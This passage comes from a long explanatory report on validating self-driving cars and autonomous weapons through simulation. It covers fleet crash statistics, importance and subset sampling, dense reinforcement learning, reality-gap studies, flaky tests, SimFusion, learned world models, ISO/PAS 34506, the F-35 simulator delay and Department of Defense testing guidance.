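The upper bound is far below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about 1.9 serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and would have none about 15% of the time. So the −100% difference that Waymo's page lists for Atlanta is weak evidence by itself. Crashes with any injury are more informative, since Waymo had about seven in Atlanta and human drivers would have had about 56.

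Evidence from other cities also helps if the new city resembles them. Millions of miles driven in Phoenix would be weak evidence of how often a system would fail in a city with icy roads.

A software update raises a similar problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each. A new release starts with no miles of its own. To show that its rate of serious crashes is below the human rate, it would need about 14 million miles without one. At four million miles a week, a figure assumed here for illustration, that takes less than a month. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year, by which time another release may have replaced it. Most of the software usually stays the same between releases, so the old miles still count for something, but a small change can introduce a serious defect. (A later section covers Waymo's recalls.)

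Fleet data also arrive after the release, when the public has already been exposed to the risk. Waymo therefore judges each release beforehand by other methods and later checks those judgements against the fleet's record.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a test based on crashes caused by people can't show mistakes that only a machine would make. The result is also a share of past crashes avoided, not a rate of crashes per mile.

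### Counting crashes in a simulator

A team could estimate the crash rate by running random simulations and counting the crashes. If each run has a probability $r$ of ending in a crash, $N$ runs produce about $Nr$ crashes. The estimate then has a relative error (its standard error divided by the true value) of about $1/\sqrt{Nr}$, so reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 crashes.

A car might crash only when two things coincide, such as low sun dazzling the camera and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. If each happens independently in one run out of 1,000, the car crashes in one run out of a million. A team would then need about 100 million runs to see 100 crashes.

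In Warner and colleagues' tests of a commercial truck planner, described in the previous section, each random run took about 47 seconds on a computer that cost $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 100 million runs would take one computer about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could pay that once, but could hardly pay it for every scenario and every release.

### Importance sampling

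Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for this in the arithmetic. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a situation $x$. The team draws situations from another distribution, $q(x)$, which favours the dangerous ones, and estimates the crash rate as

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

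Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight $p/q$ undoes the exaggeration. If $q$ makes a situation 1,000 times as common as it really is, a crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In the example, the team could switch on each condition in half of the runs. Both are then present in a quarter of the runs, all of which end in a crash. The real probability of the combination is 0.000001, so each crash has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.25 = 0.000004. In 300 runs, the team should see about 75 crashes, and the estimate is

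$$\frac{75 \times 0.000004}{300} = 0.000001$$

This is the correct rate. Since a quarter of the runs end in a crash, the relative error after $N$ runs is $\sqrt{0.75/(0.25N)} = \sqrt{3/N}$, or 10% for 300 runs. The computer finishes in about four hours instead of 150 years.

The method requires $q$ to give some probability to every situation in which the car could crash. Otherwise, some crashes can never appear in the runs, and the estimate will tend to be too low.

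Meeting this condition is not always enough. Suppose the car also has a defect that causes a crash in one run out of 100,000 when neither condition is present. Only about 75 of the 300 runs have neither condition, so the team has less than one chance in 1,000 of seeing the defect. It will almost certainly report a rate of one in a million, with an error of about 10%, when the true rate is about 11 in a million. The calculated error reflects only the failures that turned up. One safeguard is to add plain random runs. By the rule of three, 300,000 of them without a crash would put the overall rate below about one in 100,000.

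### What if the assumed probabilities are wrong?

The formula also gives a wrong estimate if $p$ is wrong. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera in one run out of 100, ten times as often as the team assumed. The true crash rate is then ten in a million. But the team still simulates the dazzling sun in half of the runs and gives each crash a weight of 0.000004, so its estimate remains one in a million. With 30,000 runs, the relative sampling error would shrink from 10% to 1%, but the estimate would still be ten times too low. Plain random sampling would give the same wrong answer, because it would use the same wrong probability for low sun.

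Assuming independence can cause an even larger error. If pedestrians often cross when the sun is low, one might step out in 1 of every 10 runs in which the sun dazzles the camera, rather than 1 of every 1,000. The true rate would then be 100 times the estimate, even though the team had each separate probability right.

The remedy is to measure how often the conditions occur on real roads, which is far easier than measuring how often crashes occur. Observing about 100,000 encounters would give the frequency of a one-in-1,000 condition to within 10%, without requiring any crashes. Measuring how often two rare conditions coincide is harder. If they are independent, it takes as many observations as measuring the crash rate in the example.

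### Many small choices

It is easy to choose a good $q$ for two conditions, but harder for a drive through traffic, which involves thousands of choices because every nearby driver can brake, accelerate or change lanes at any moment. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an approach that makes the surrounding drivers more aggressive than normal, then uses the weights to recover the crash rate for ordinary traffic.

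Over a long drive, however, the weights can vary widely, because the weight of a run is the product of $p/q$ over all its steps. If the ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the product can be anywhere from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the average, and the estimate may be no better than one from plain sampling.

Subset simulation, which comes from structural engineering, avoids having to choose $q$. It splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. The team might start with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 in which the car came closest to hitting something. It makes small random changes to these runs to produce 1,000 new ones, accepting changes in a way that respects the real probabilities and rejecting any run that is less dangerous than the 100 it started from. Then it again keeps the closest tenth, and so on until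 the cars collide. If this takes six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the crash rate is

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001$$

This method needs about 6,000 runs instead of many millions. The relative error would be about 23% if the runs were independent, but it is somewhat larger in practice because each batch is generated from the one before. The method also depends on a danger score that rises as a crash approaches, and Naziri and Stocco's results in the previous section showed that some crashes start from situations with scores that indicate safety.

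### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended importance sampling to much more complicated traffic. Its simulated drivers behave like drivers in recorded traffic except at a few selected moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, $p$ and $q$ are the same, so the ratio is one, which keeps the product from varying too widely.

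The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making the final estimate more precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a related task because nearly all the training data was uneventful driving. They therefore removed every moment when a crash was not possible in the near term and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

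They then compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

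In the last two tests, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove around a physical track and reacted to simulated vehicles. Nobody could run 25 million tests on a track, so these two ratios compare the method with a calculated figure rather than a measured one.

The first row has better support because Feng and colleagues checked it against 234 million simulations of ordinary traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the rate was close to the one in ordinary traffic. The check is imprecise because, at 0.158 crashes per million runs, those simulations produced only about 37 crashes. That is enough to reveal a tenfold error, but possibly not one of 20%.

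It is worth checking the estimated crash rate against ordinary runs. When the researchers used a different training procedure, the traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Without the ordinary runs, the growing number of crashes would have made the procedure seem to be working.

All of these estimates treat recorded traffic as the true $p$. The study varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but left weather and several other conditions for later work. People may also drive differently around a car with nobody in it than around the human-driven cars in the recordings. The 2,100-fold saving makes the crash rate in the model much easier to calculate, but does not make the model match real traffic more closely.

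### The truck study of July 2026

Warner and colleagues used importance sampling in their July 2026 study to find failures, but did not estimate a failure rate. In the cut-in scenario, the typical error in the other car's perceived position was one metre plus 2% of the distance along the road, and 20 centimetres plus 0.6% of the distance to the side. A car 50 metres ahead would typically appear about two metres too near or too far.

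The study compared plain random errors with adaptive stress testing (AST) and diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), both described in the previous section. DiFS resembles subset simulation because it repeatedly keeps the most dangerous 30% of its error patterns, but the researchers did not multiply the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the probability of failure.

| Method | Runs | Share ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
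|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The simulation effort reported for each method excludes its training runs. AST also caused a collision in all 200 additional runs in which the researchers moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away.

None of these percentages is the truck's failure rate. AST and DiFS searched for errors that would cause collisions, so 94.6% and 3.1% are crash rates under $q$. To estimate the rate under $p$, the researchers needed to weight each collision by $p/q$, and they did not report doing so. The weights would probably have changed the ranking. AST's error patterns were far less probable than those of DiFS, so its many collisions might have added almost nothing to the weighted total.

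The random runs do allow an estimate. By the rule of three, no collisions in 2,000 runs puts the failure rate below 0.15% per cut-in. If a truck met one such cut-in every 100 miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, that bound would still allow 15 collisions per million miles from this scenario alone. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about four crashes of all kinds over that distance. Two thousand runs without a collision are therefore too few to show that the truck is as safe as a human driver, even in one scenario.

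The sensor errors were as large as a safety requirement might allow, so Warner and colleagues reason that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. If so, the bound would hold for any truck that meets the requirement. But that follows only if software that handles large errors also handles small ones, and most of the systems that Li and colleagues tested lacked this kind of consistency. Those tests varied the traffic and not the sensor errors, so the commercial planner may not have this flaw. Warner's team would have to run the cases with smaller sensor errors to find out.

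## When can a simulated result be trusted?

Apart from the fleet records, the failures and failure rates in the last two sections came from simulators or from real cars among simulated traffic. They matter only if the physical system would behave in much the same way. The difference between simulated and physical behavior, called the reality gap, can lead a test team into two kinds of error. A false alarm, which is a failure in the simulator that would not happen on the road, wastes engineers' time. A missed failure, in which a system passes in the simulator but would fail on the road, is usually worse because nobody investigates the pass.

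### The same course, simulated and real

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matching tests in a simulator and with a physical model car, which carried a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks a few metres across. They tested two kinds of driving software, an end-to-end neural network that steered from camera images and a modular system that used the depth sensor to find obstacles before planning a path around them.

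They also ran two kinds of test that fall between simulation and reality. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves, but its software receives simulated sensor data. In a mixed-reality test, the software receives real sensor data with simulated objects drawn in. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane:

| Course and software | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real test |
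|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy course, depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, the simulator was right every time. On the hard course, every failure it predicted for the camera system was a false alarm, and the depth-sensor system passed all eight simulated runs of a test that the real car failed half the time. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator missed every failure of the camera system.

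The tests in between help locate the cause. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing replaced the simulated physics with a real car, but its results were still wrong in all five runs with the camera. Mixed reality also replaced most of the simulated sensor data with real data, and its failure counts matched the real ones throughout. The researchers then gave the modular software the true positions of the obstacles on the hard course. The real car passed all eight runs, so its earlier failures came from perception.

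Only four runs failed on the hard course with the depth sensor, all of them with the real car. If the simulated and real cars had been equally likely to fail, all four failures would still have occurred in real runs about 4% of the time. The simulator's fairly crude graphics may also have widened the gap between simulated and real results. The researchers expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems to a different degree, but they tested neither.

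### Where the gap comes from

Sensor models can cause both false alarms and missed failures. The simulated images caused false alarms because they looked so different from the real ones used to train the neural network that it left the lane while avoiding obstacles. The simulated depth sensor caused missed failures because its data was too clean. The software detected obstacles in good time in simulation, but the real sensor picked some of them up late.

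Errors in the physics can be just as lopsided. With the same steering commands, the simulated car turned in a circle with an average radius of 0.98 metres in either direction, while the real car's radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The researchers suspect that the model had been tuned on right turns. A simulated car that turns too tightly can avoid an obstacle that the real one would hit.

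The simulated car also stopped in 12% less distance than the real one. An error of that size would change the verdict on the car and the parked van from the first section. That car braked in 13.8 metres and stopped two metres short of the pedestrian. If the true braking distance were 15.7 metres, it would stop only about 14 centimetres short and fail the test. (A full-size car's simulator may of course be much better than a model car's.)

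Timing errors can hide slow reactions, as the fast office computer did in the first section. A simulator that pauses the simulated world while the software computes has the same effect. An overloaded test computer can cause the opposite error by dropping camera images that the car's own computer would have handled.

Whether a result can be trusted also depends on how the simulated people behave. Drivers who always leave the car plenty of room will hide its failures, while drivers who never brake will run into it and cause false alarms. Events missing from the simulator can cause missed failures but not false alarms. If no simulated street ever floods, for example, more runs will not reveal what the car does in a flood.

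Researchers have studied these sources unevenly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to narrow it. Of these, 84 dealt only with perception, 21 only with the vehicle's physical response and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. None focused mainly on localisation, the car's estimate of its own position.

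### Validating a simulator, step by step

The first step in validating a simulator is to state what it will be used for, because nobody can validate it for every purpose at once. Suppose the team with the parked van wants to know whether the car will stay at least a metre from a pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead, at speeds of 30 to 50 km/h on a dry road in daylight. The team then knows what the simulator has to get right, including the reaction delay, the braking and the moment when the camera detects a half-hidden person. The team can probably ignore errors in the shape of distant buildings.

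The team then runs matched tests. It drives the real car at a soft dummy on a track, records the speed, the grip, the light and the dummy's movements, and recreates each run in the simulator. These runs should be separate from the ones engineers used to tune the simulator, because a tuned model tends to fit its tuning data even if it is wrong elsewhere.

The team should compare the spread of the results as well as the averages. Suppose the real car stops 2.0 metres from the dummy on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, and the simulated car stops 2.1 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The averages are close, but if the distances follow a bell curve, the real car fails by stopping less than a metre away in about 5% of runs, and the simulated car practically never does. The probable reason is that the simulator's brakes and reaction times hardly vary.

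The team also needs an acceptance limit, preferably chosen before it sees the results. It might require the average simulated distance to be within half a metre of the real one at each speed, with a similar spread. If the simulated car then stops 1.2 metres away on average, the real average could be as low as 0.7, so the simulation has not settled whether the car passes. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating such results as unresolved and using them to decide where to do more physical testing. A team worried about missing failures can require a larger margin in simulation, but it will get more false alarms.

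The last step is to record the conditions under which the simulator met the limit. Here they are a range of speeds on a dry road in daylight, so the matched tests give little support to a simulated result for a wet road at night. UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles recommend that developers justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios they used for validation. The comparison also applies only to the versions of the simulator and car that were tested, and a new camera or a retrained network can make parts of it irrelevant.

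Published studies often fall well short of this. Of the 235 studies in the review, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three measured all four links that matter: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic images help a tester little if the car behaves as before, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time. The review could not determine how many studies had traced a simulator error through to a changed verdict.

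### Why agreement on ordinary tests is weak evidence

Overall agreement between a simulator and physical tests is a poor measure of the simulator when failures are rare. If a car fails one physical test in 100 and the simulator passes it every time, the simulator agrees with reality 99% of the time but misses every failure. The useful figures are the share of real failures that also occur in the simulator and the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality.

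The first of these takes many physical tests to measure. By the rule of three from the previous section, to show that its simulator misses fewer than 5% of real failures, a team needs about 60 real failures, all of which the simulator reproduces. If the car fails once in 100 physical tests, the team needs about 6,000 tests to collect that many failures. It can run far fewer by choosing tests that the car is likely to fail, but then it has to argue that the failures in those tests resemble the car's other failures.

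Errors that cancel out in ordinary conditions may also fail to cancel in rare ones. Suppose the real car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, while the simulated car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8.8. At 50 km/h, both need about 18 metres to stop, so a matched test at that speed would reveal neither error. At 80 km/h, the real car needs 41.9 metres and the simulated one 39.2, so the simulated car would stop before reaching a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, but the real car would hit them. Comparing the delay and the braking separately would expose both errors at any speed.

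This is a difficulty for the methods in the previous two sections, because searches for failures, and importance sampling in particular, concentrate their runs in dangerous conditions, where the simulator has usually been checked against the fewest physical tests. It makes sense to spend much of the physical testing budget on the close calls that a search finds. Mixed reality is useful here because a real car can swerve around a simulated pedestrian without endangering anybody.

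### Identical runs with different results

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives several causes in robots, including neural networks that take slightly longer on some runs and delays in messages between programs. If a camera image arrives a few hundredths of a second late, the next command can also be late, which changes the next image. These differences can grow until two runs of the same test look quite different.

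Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). They blamed unintended randomness from sources such as bugs in the simulator and its rendering engine. The two results come from different setups, so neither is a general rate, but a team would be unwise to assume its simulator is free of the problem.

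Flaky tests make it hard to compare two versions of the driving software. If a car fails a scenario in 30% of runs, a new version that is just as likely to fail will still pass a single run 70% of the time, and may look like an improvement. Five runs raise the chance of seeing at least one failure to 83%. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. Discarding them is reasonable for building a clean dataset, but it may be a mistake in safety testing because a car that only just avoids a crash is especially likely to give mixed results.

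A simulator that gives the same result every time a test is repeated cannot reproduce the behavior of a vehicle that fails only some of the time. The small car with the depth sensor, for example, failed four of eight real runs on the same course. It is better to remove accidental randomness from the simulator, add the variation that engineers have measured in the real system, and report the share of runs that fail.

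Another remedy is to run each scenario in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises tests that have the same outcome in two simulators, on the assumption that these are less likely to be flaky. This should filter out some false alarms caused by the quirks of one simulator, but not errors that the simulators share. For example, if both leave out spray from lorries, they may produce the same wrong result for a motorway in the rain.

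### SimFusion: cheap and detailed simulators together

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between simulators to save time. Its fast simulators use simple formulas for the car's motion and, in the braking and cut-in tests, give the software the position of every obstacle. Its detailed simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.tech, model the physics more fully, and in the braking tests the software has to find obstacles in simulated lidar data. The fast simulators run 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

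The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained classifiers to predict, from settings such as speed and distance, whether the test verdict would be the same in both. A genetic algorithm then searched for failures, running each scenario in the less detailed simulator if the predicted chance of agreement was above 80% and in the detailed one otherwise.

They compared this with using either simulator alone and with a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the danger score and skips some of the simulations. Each method had the same search time on a given scenario. The table shows the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed:

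| Scenario | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone and used 31% fewer detailed runs. The search time excludes the runs that later confirmed the failures and the paired runs that trained the classifier. The paired runs took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, one of the two driving systems. With that training included, SimFusion's average time per confirmed failure rises from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate.

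The classifier accounts for only part of the headline improvement. SimFusion outperformed a random choice between the simulators by only 17% on Autoware Mini and 22% on the other system, a motion planner called FrenetiX. If those percentages refer to the number of failures, most of the gain over detailed-only testing came simply from using both simulators.

SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator, this time using the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% of them failed, and in the highway scenario 16% failed. A pass from the less detailed simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier has selected that simulator.

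The paired runs support the same conclusion. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but in nearly all of these, both reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper's figures conflict on which system had the higher agreement and on whether the less detailed simulator gave more false alarms or missed more failures. On either reading, the less detailed simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures found in the detailed one.

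"Confirmed" here means confirmed by another simulator. The researchers ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in each step, but the verdict in the pedestrian scenario depended on a margin of one metre. SimFusion is a promising way to find candidate failures quickly, but someone still has to determine which of them would happen to a real car.

### Learned simulators

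A conventional simulator calculates a camera image from shapes, materials and lights that people have specified. A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on a large amount of video and sensor data. It generates the sensor data the car would receive next, given the car's recent sensor data and actions.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words, moving road users or sending the car along a different route. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

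Such a model is useful mainly because it can simulate events that the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model also lets the simulated car leave a recorded route. Methods that reconstruct a scene from a recording tend to fail off that route, much as replay does, but a learned model can generate a plausible version of the missing view.

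A plausible simulated view may still be wrong, and the error is hard to bound for several reasons. The most basic is that there are no physical tests of the rarest events to compare with the simulation. Waymo could compare a generated wet street with thousands of real ones, but it has no lidar recording of its car meeting an elephant. The model has to infer what the lidar would record, partly from ordinary video without lidar data.

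Engineers can check the parts of a conventional model separately, for example by measuring a tyre's grip and comparing it with the value in the simulator. A neural network may have no such value to look up, so a small change in the scene could alter the simulated grip without anyone noticing. Testing the network on many scenes gives an average error for similar scenes, but it doesn't show how large the error in the next scene could be.

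Small errors can also build up, because the model generates each moment from the ones before it. If a simulated pedestrian drifted by one centimetre per frame at ten frames a second, the error would reach a metre in ten seconds. Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable and describes a more efficient version that can run them. Its announcement contains no error figures for either version.

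Even without a real elephant to compare against, engineers can test whether the simulated camera and lidar put the animal at the same distance, whether it keeps its size as the car approaches and whether other drivers react sensibly. They can also hold back recordings of unusual real events, have the model generate the rest of each one from its first few seconds and compare the results with the recordings. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review, even a good match does not show that the model is right once the car does something different from the recording.

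For now, learned simulators seem better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they happen. If the car hits a generated elephant, engineers can judge whether the case reveals a real defect. Concluding that the car is safe around elephants because it avoided 10,000 generated ones depends much more on the simulator being accurate.

### An international standard for simulators

On 7 October 2026, ISO, the international standards body, published ISO/PAS 34506, its first scheme for judging virtual test environments for automated driving (ISO, 2026). It covers both closed-loop environments and open-loop ones, in which the car's actions do not affect what it sees next. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

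According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme qualifies a simulator at three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, the process of developing it and the way people use it. In the van example, performance would include whether simulated stopping distances match real ones. Development would include how engineers test and record changes to the simulator, and use would include whether the team keeps to the speeds and weather for which it has evidence. All three levels are needed because an accurate simulator can still mislead if someone updates it carelessly or applies it to snow.

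The document does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or of the vehicle's dynamics, so a developer has to validate its camera model by other means. This exclusion is important because sensor data were the main source of wrong verdicts in the experiment with the small car. Checking only the whole environment could also miss errors that cancel out, like the delay and the braking in the example above. The scheme doesn't assess the driving system either, so a qualified simulator is not evidence that the car tested in it is safe.

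Manufacturers can use the scheme to support their evidence under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the document, welcomed it and said he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods. This suggests that it does not yet fully cover learned simulators.

### The F-35 simulator that was not ready

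The F-35 programme offers a rare public example of a simulator failing validation when a large decision depended on it. The F-35 is a piloted fighter aircraft, not an autonomous weapon, but its testers, like those of autonomous systems, needed to see how it would perform in conditions they could not reproduce on a real range, in this case complex missions against modern air defences. The simulator, called the Joint Simulation Environment, runs the aircraft's own mission software alongside models of other weapons and threats, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), a report by the auditors of the US Congress.

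In August 2020, the F-35 programme office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft's capabilities and that testers could not use it until engineers had fixed it. GAO reported that this delayed the remaining tests and the decision to begin full-rate production, the point at which a programme has shown acceptable performance and reliability. The simulator was still the main cause of delay in April 2022, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022).

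The programme accredited the simulator (formally accepted it for this use) in September 2023, after three years of repairs that had delayed about a month of testing. Testers ran the last 64 scenarios that same month, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

The programme was right to refuse results from a simulator that misrepresented the aircraft. But the refusal delayed formal approval much more than production. The Pentagon kept buying aircraft, at a planned rate of up to 152 a year, and factories had been working at or near the full rate for several years before the approval. By then they had delivered more than 900 aircraft, over a third of the planned total. Any serious fault revealed by the 64 scenarios would have required repairs to aircraft already in service.

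## How are autonomous weapons tested in simulation?

Developers of autonomous weapons use many of the same simulators and search methods as developers of self-driving cars. Their job is harder because a weapon has to work while people are trying to make it fail. They also have far less real-world experience to check a simulation against.

### Why weapons are harder to test than cars

Engineers can estimate a self-driving car's crash rate from the probability of each situation on the road. In war, those probabilities depend partly on the weapon's own weaknesses, because the enemy can exploit them. Suppose a drone mistakes a decoy for a tank only when the decoy stands at a particular angle. If decoys are placed at random and one in 1,000 stands at that angle, the drone's error rate is 0.1%. An enemy who discovers the angle can turn every decoy that way, and the error rate could approach 100%.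 A failure rate can therefore become useless as soon as the enemy changes tactics, so testers also need to know how bad the worst weakness is and how easily an enemy could find it.

The simulated enemy may be wrong. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense warns testers that they have no data on how US adversaries would behave in a future conflict, and that these countries hide their plans and tactics and mislead American observers about them. A carmaker can check its model of pedestrians by filming real ones, but a weapons team may have only intelligence reports for checking its model of a foreign radar.

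Weapons also have no operating record comparable to Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Taxis carry passengers every day, but a weapon may go years without engaging a target, and each live trial needs a range, safety staff and often a munition.

Missions change too. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do it with the same bomb. An autonomous weapon has no crew to improvise, so its testers will probably have to show that it can do a new job.

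Simulations of weapons must also cover more conditions than simulations of cars. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces, and estimates that these could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Coley and colleagues add that military sensors are generally more capable than a car's and need more complex models, and that some, such as sonar, have no use on a car. The enemy may also be jamming the sensors. Coley and colleagues cite a NATO report that found, as early as 1985, a general lack of procedures for validating missile simulations.

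### From mission to live test

The Department of Defense recommends that testing start with the mission, before the software exists. The requirements should state which decisions the machine has to make, what it needs to know to make them, how to judge them, and the conditions in which it must make them. For example, a drone that hunts air-defence radars must decide whether a signal comes from a hostile radar. Testers might score the drone by the share of hostile radars it finds and the number of civilian radars it attacks.

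Testing then starts small, with single components such as a target detector and its camera. The team runs them through large batches of cheap simulations to learn roughly where they succeed and where they fail. It spends its more expensive tests on the conditions in between, since a test with a predictable result adds little. As the results come in, it moves on to groups of components, then to the whole machine and finally to teams of machines. The tests also become more realistic:

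| Type of test | What is real | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The software | Where does it fail, across a very large number of scenarios? |
| Processor in the loop | The software and the onboard computer | Does it decide in time? |
| Operator in the loop | The above and an operator at a simulated console | Do people trust it too much or too little? |
| Surrogate platform | The software and a substitute vehicle | Does it work outside the simulator? |
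| Live, virtual and constructive | The machine itself, facing simulated targets or threats | Does it cope with situations too dangerous or complex to stage? |
| Live developmental test | Everything, on a closed range | Do the earlier results hold? |
| Operational test | Everything, in a realistic exercise | Does it work the way troops will use it? |

A surrogate is a stand-in whose behaviour the testers already know well. Software for a new combat aircraft might fly first on a foam hobby plane, then on a small military drone called the TigerShark, then on a modified fighter and finally on the new aircraft. If the software fails on the foam plane, the team loses very little. But a surrogate may turn, climb and sense differently from the final machine, so the Department of Defense cautions that surrogate test results may not always apply to that machine.

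When an expensive test contradicts the cheap simulations, the models or their assumptions are usually flawed. The team fixes the model, reruns the earlier tests and starts another cycle with a larger part of the system. Testing should continue after the weapon enters service, because the Department of Defense accepts that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare.

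This is a sensible way to allocate a small number of live tests, but it relies on the less detailed simulations to identify the conditions that need no further testing. In the SimFusion experiments, a pass in the less detailed simulator was weak evidence of safety. A weapons team that drops the "easy" conditions should therefore also run a random sample of them in its live tests.

The Department of Defense also says that testers need less evidence about the main software if the machine carries a validated runtime monitor, a separate program that blocks unacceptable actions. This is convincing for a rule such as staying inside a geographical boundary, which a simple program can check with a position sensor. It is less convincing for a rule against attacking buses, because the monitor has to recognise a bus and may make the same mistake as the main software.

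### Software that cannot be hurried

The Department of Defense regards simulation only as a complement to live testing. Its reasons for caution include simplified assumptions, a shortage of good data and the temptation to rely too heavily on simulated results. It prefers government-owned simulators, so that the company selling the weapon doesn't also control the test.

Speed is another limitation. A simulator is most useful when it runs faster than real time, but the Department of Defense warns that some decision-making software works properly only at normal speed. For example, a drone's software might receive a sensor reading every tenth of a second and plan its route between readings. If the simulator runs ten times as fast on the same computer, the planner has only a hundredth of a second and may choose a worse route. The test would then produce failures that wouldn't happen on the real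 drone, or miss real ones.

Running at normal speed severely limits how many missions a team can simulate, so the team has to choose its scenarios very carefully. If a mission lasts four hours, one computer can simulate about 2,200 missions a year, and 1,000 computers can simulate 2.2 million. The Department of Defense describes fast simulation as a way to examine trillions of scenarios. At normal speed, those 1,000 computers would need about 450,000 years to simulate one trillion.

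### Randomised and failure-path testing

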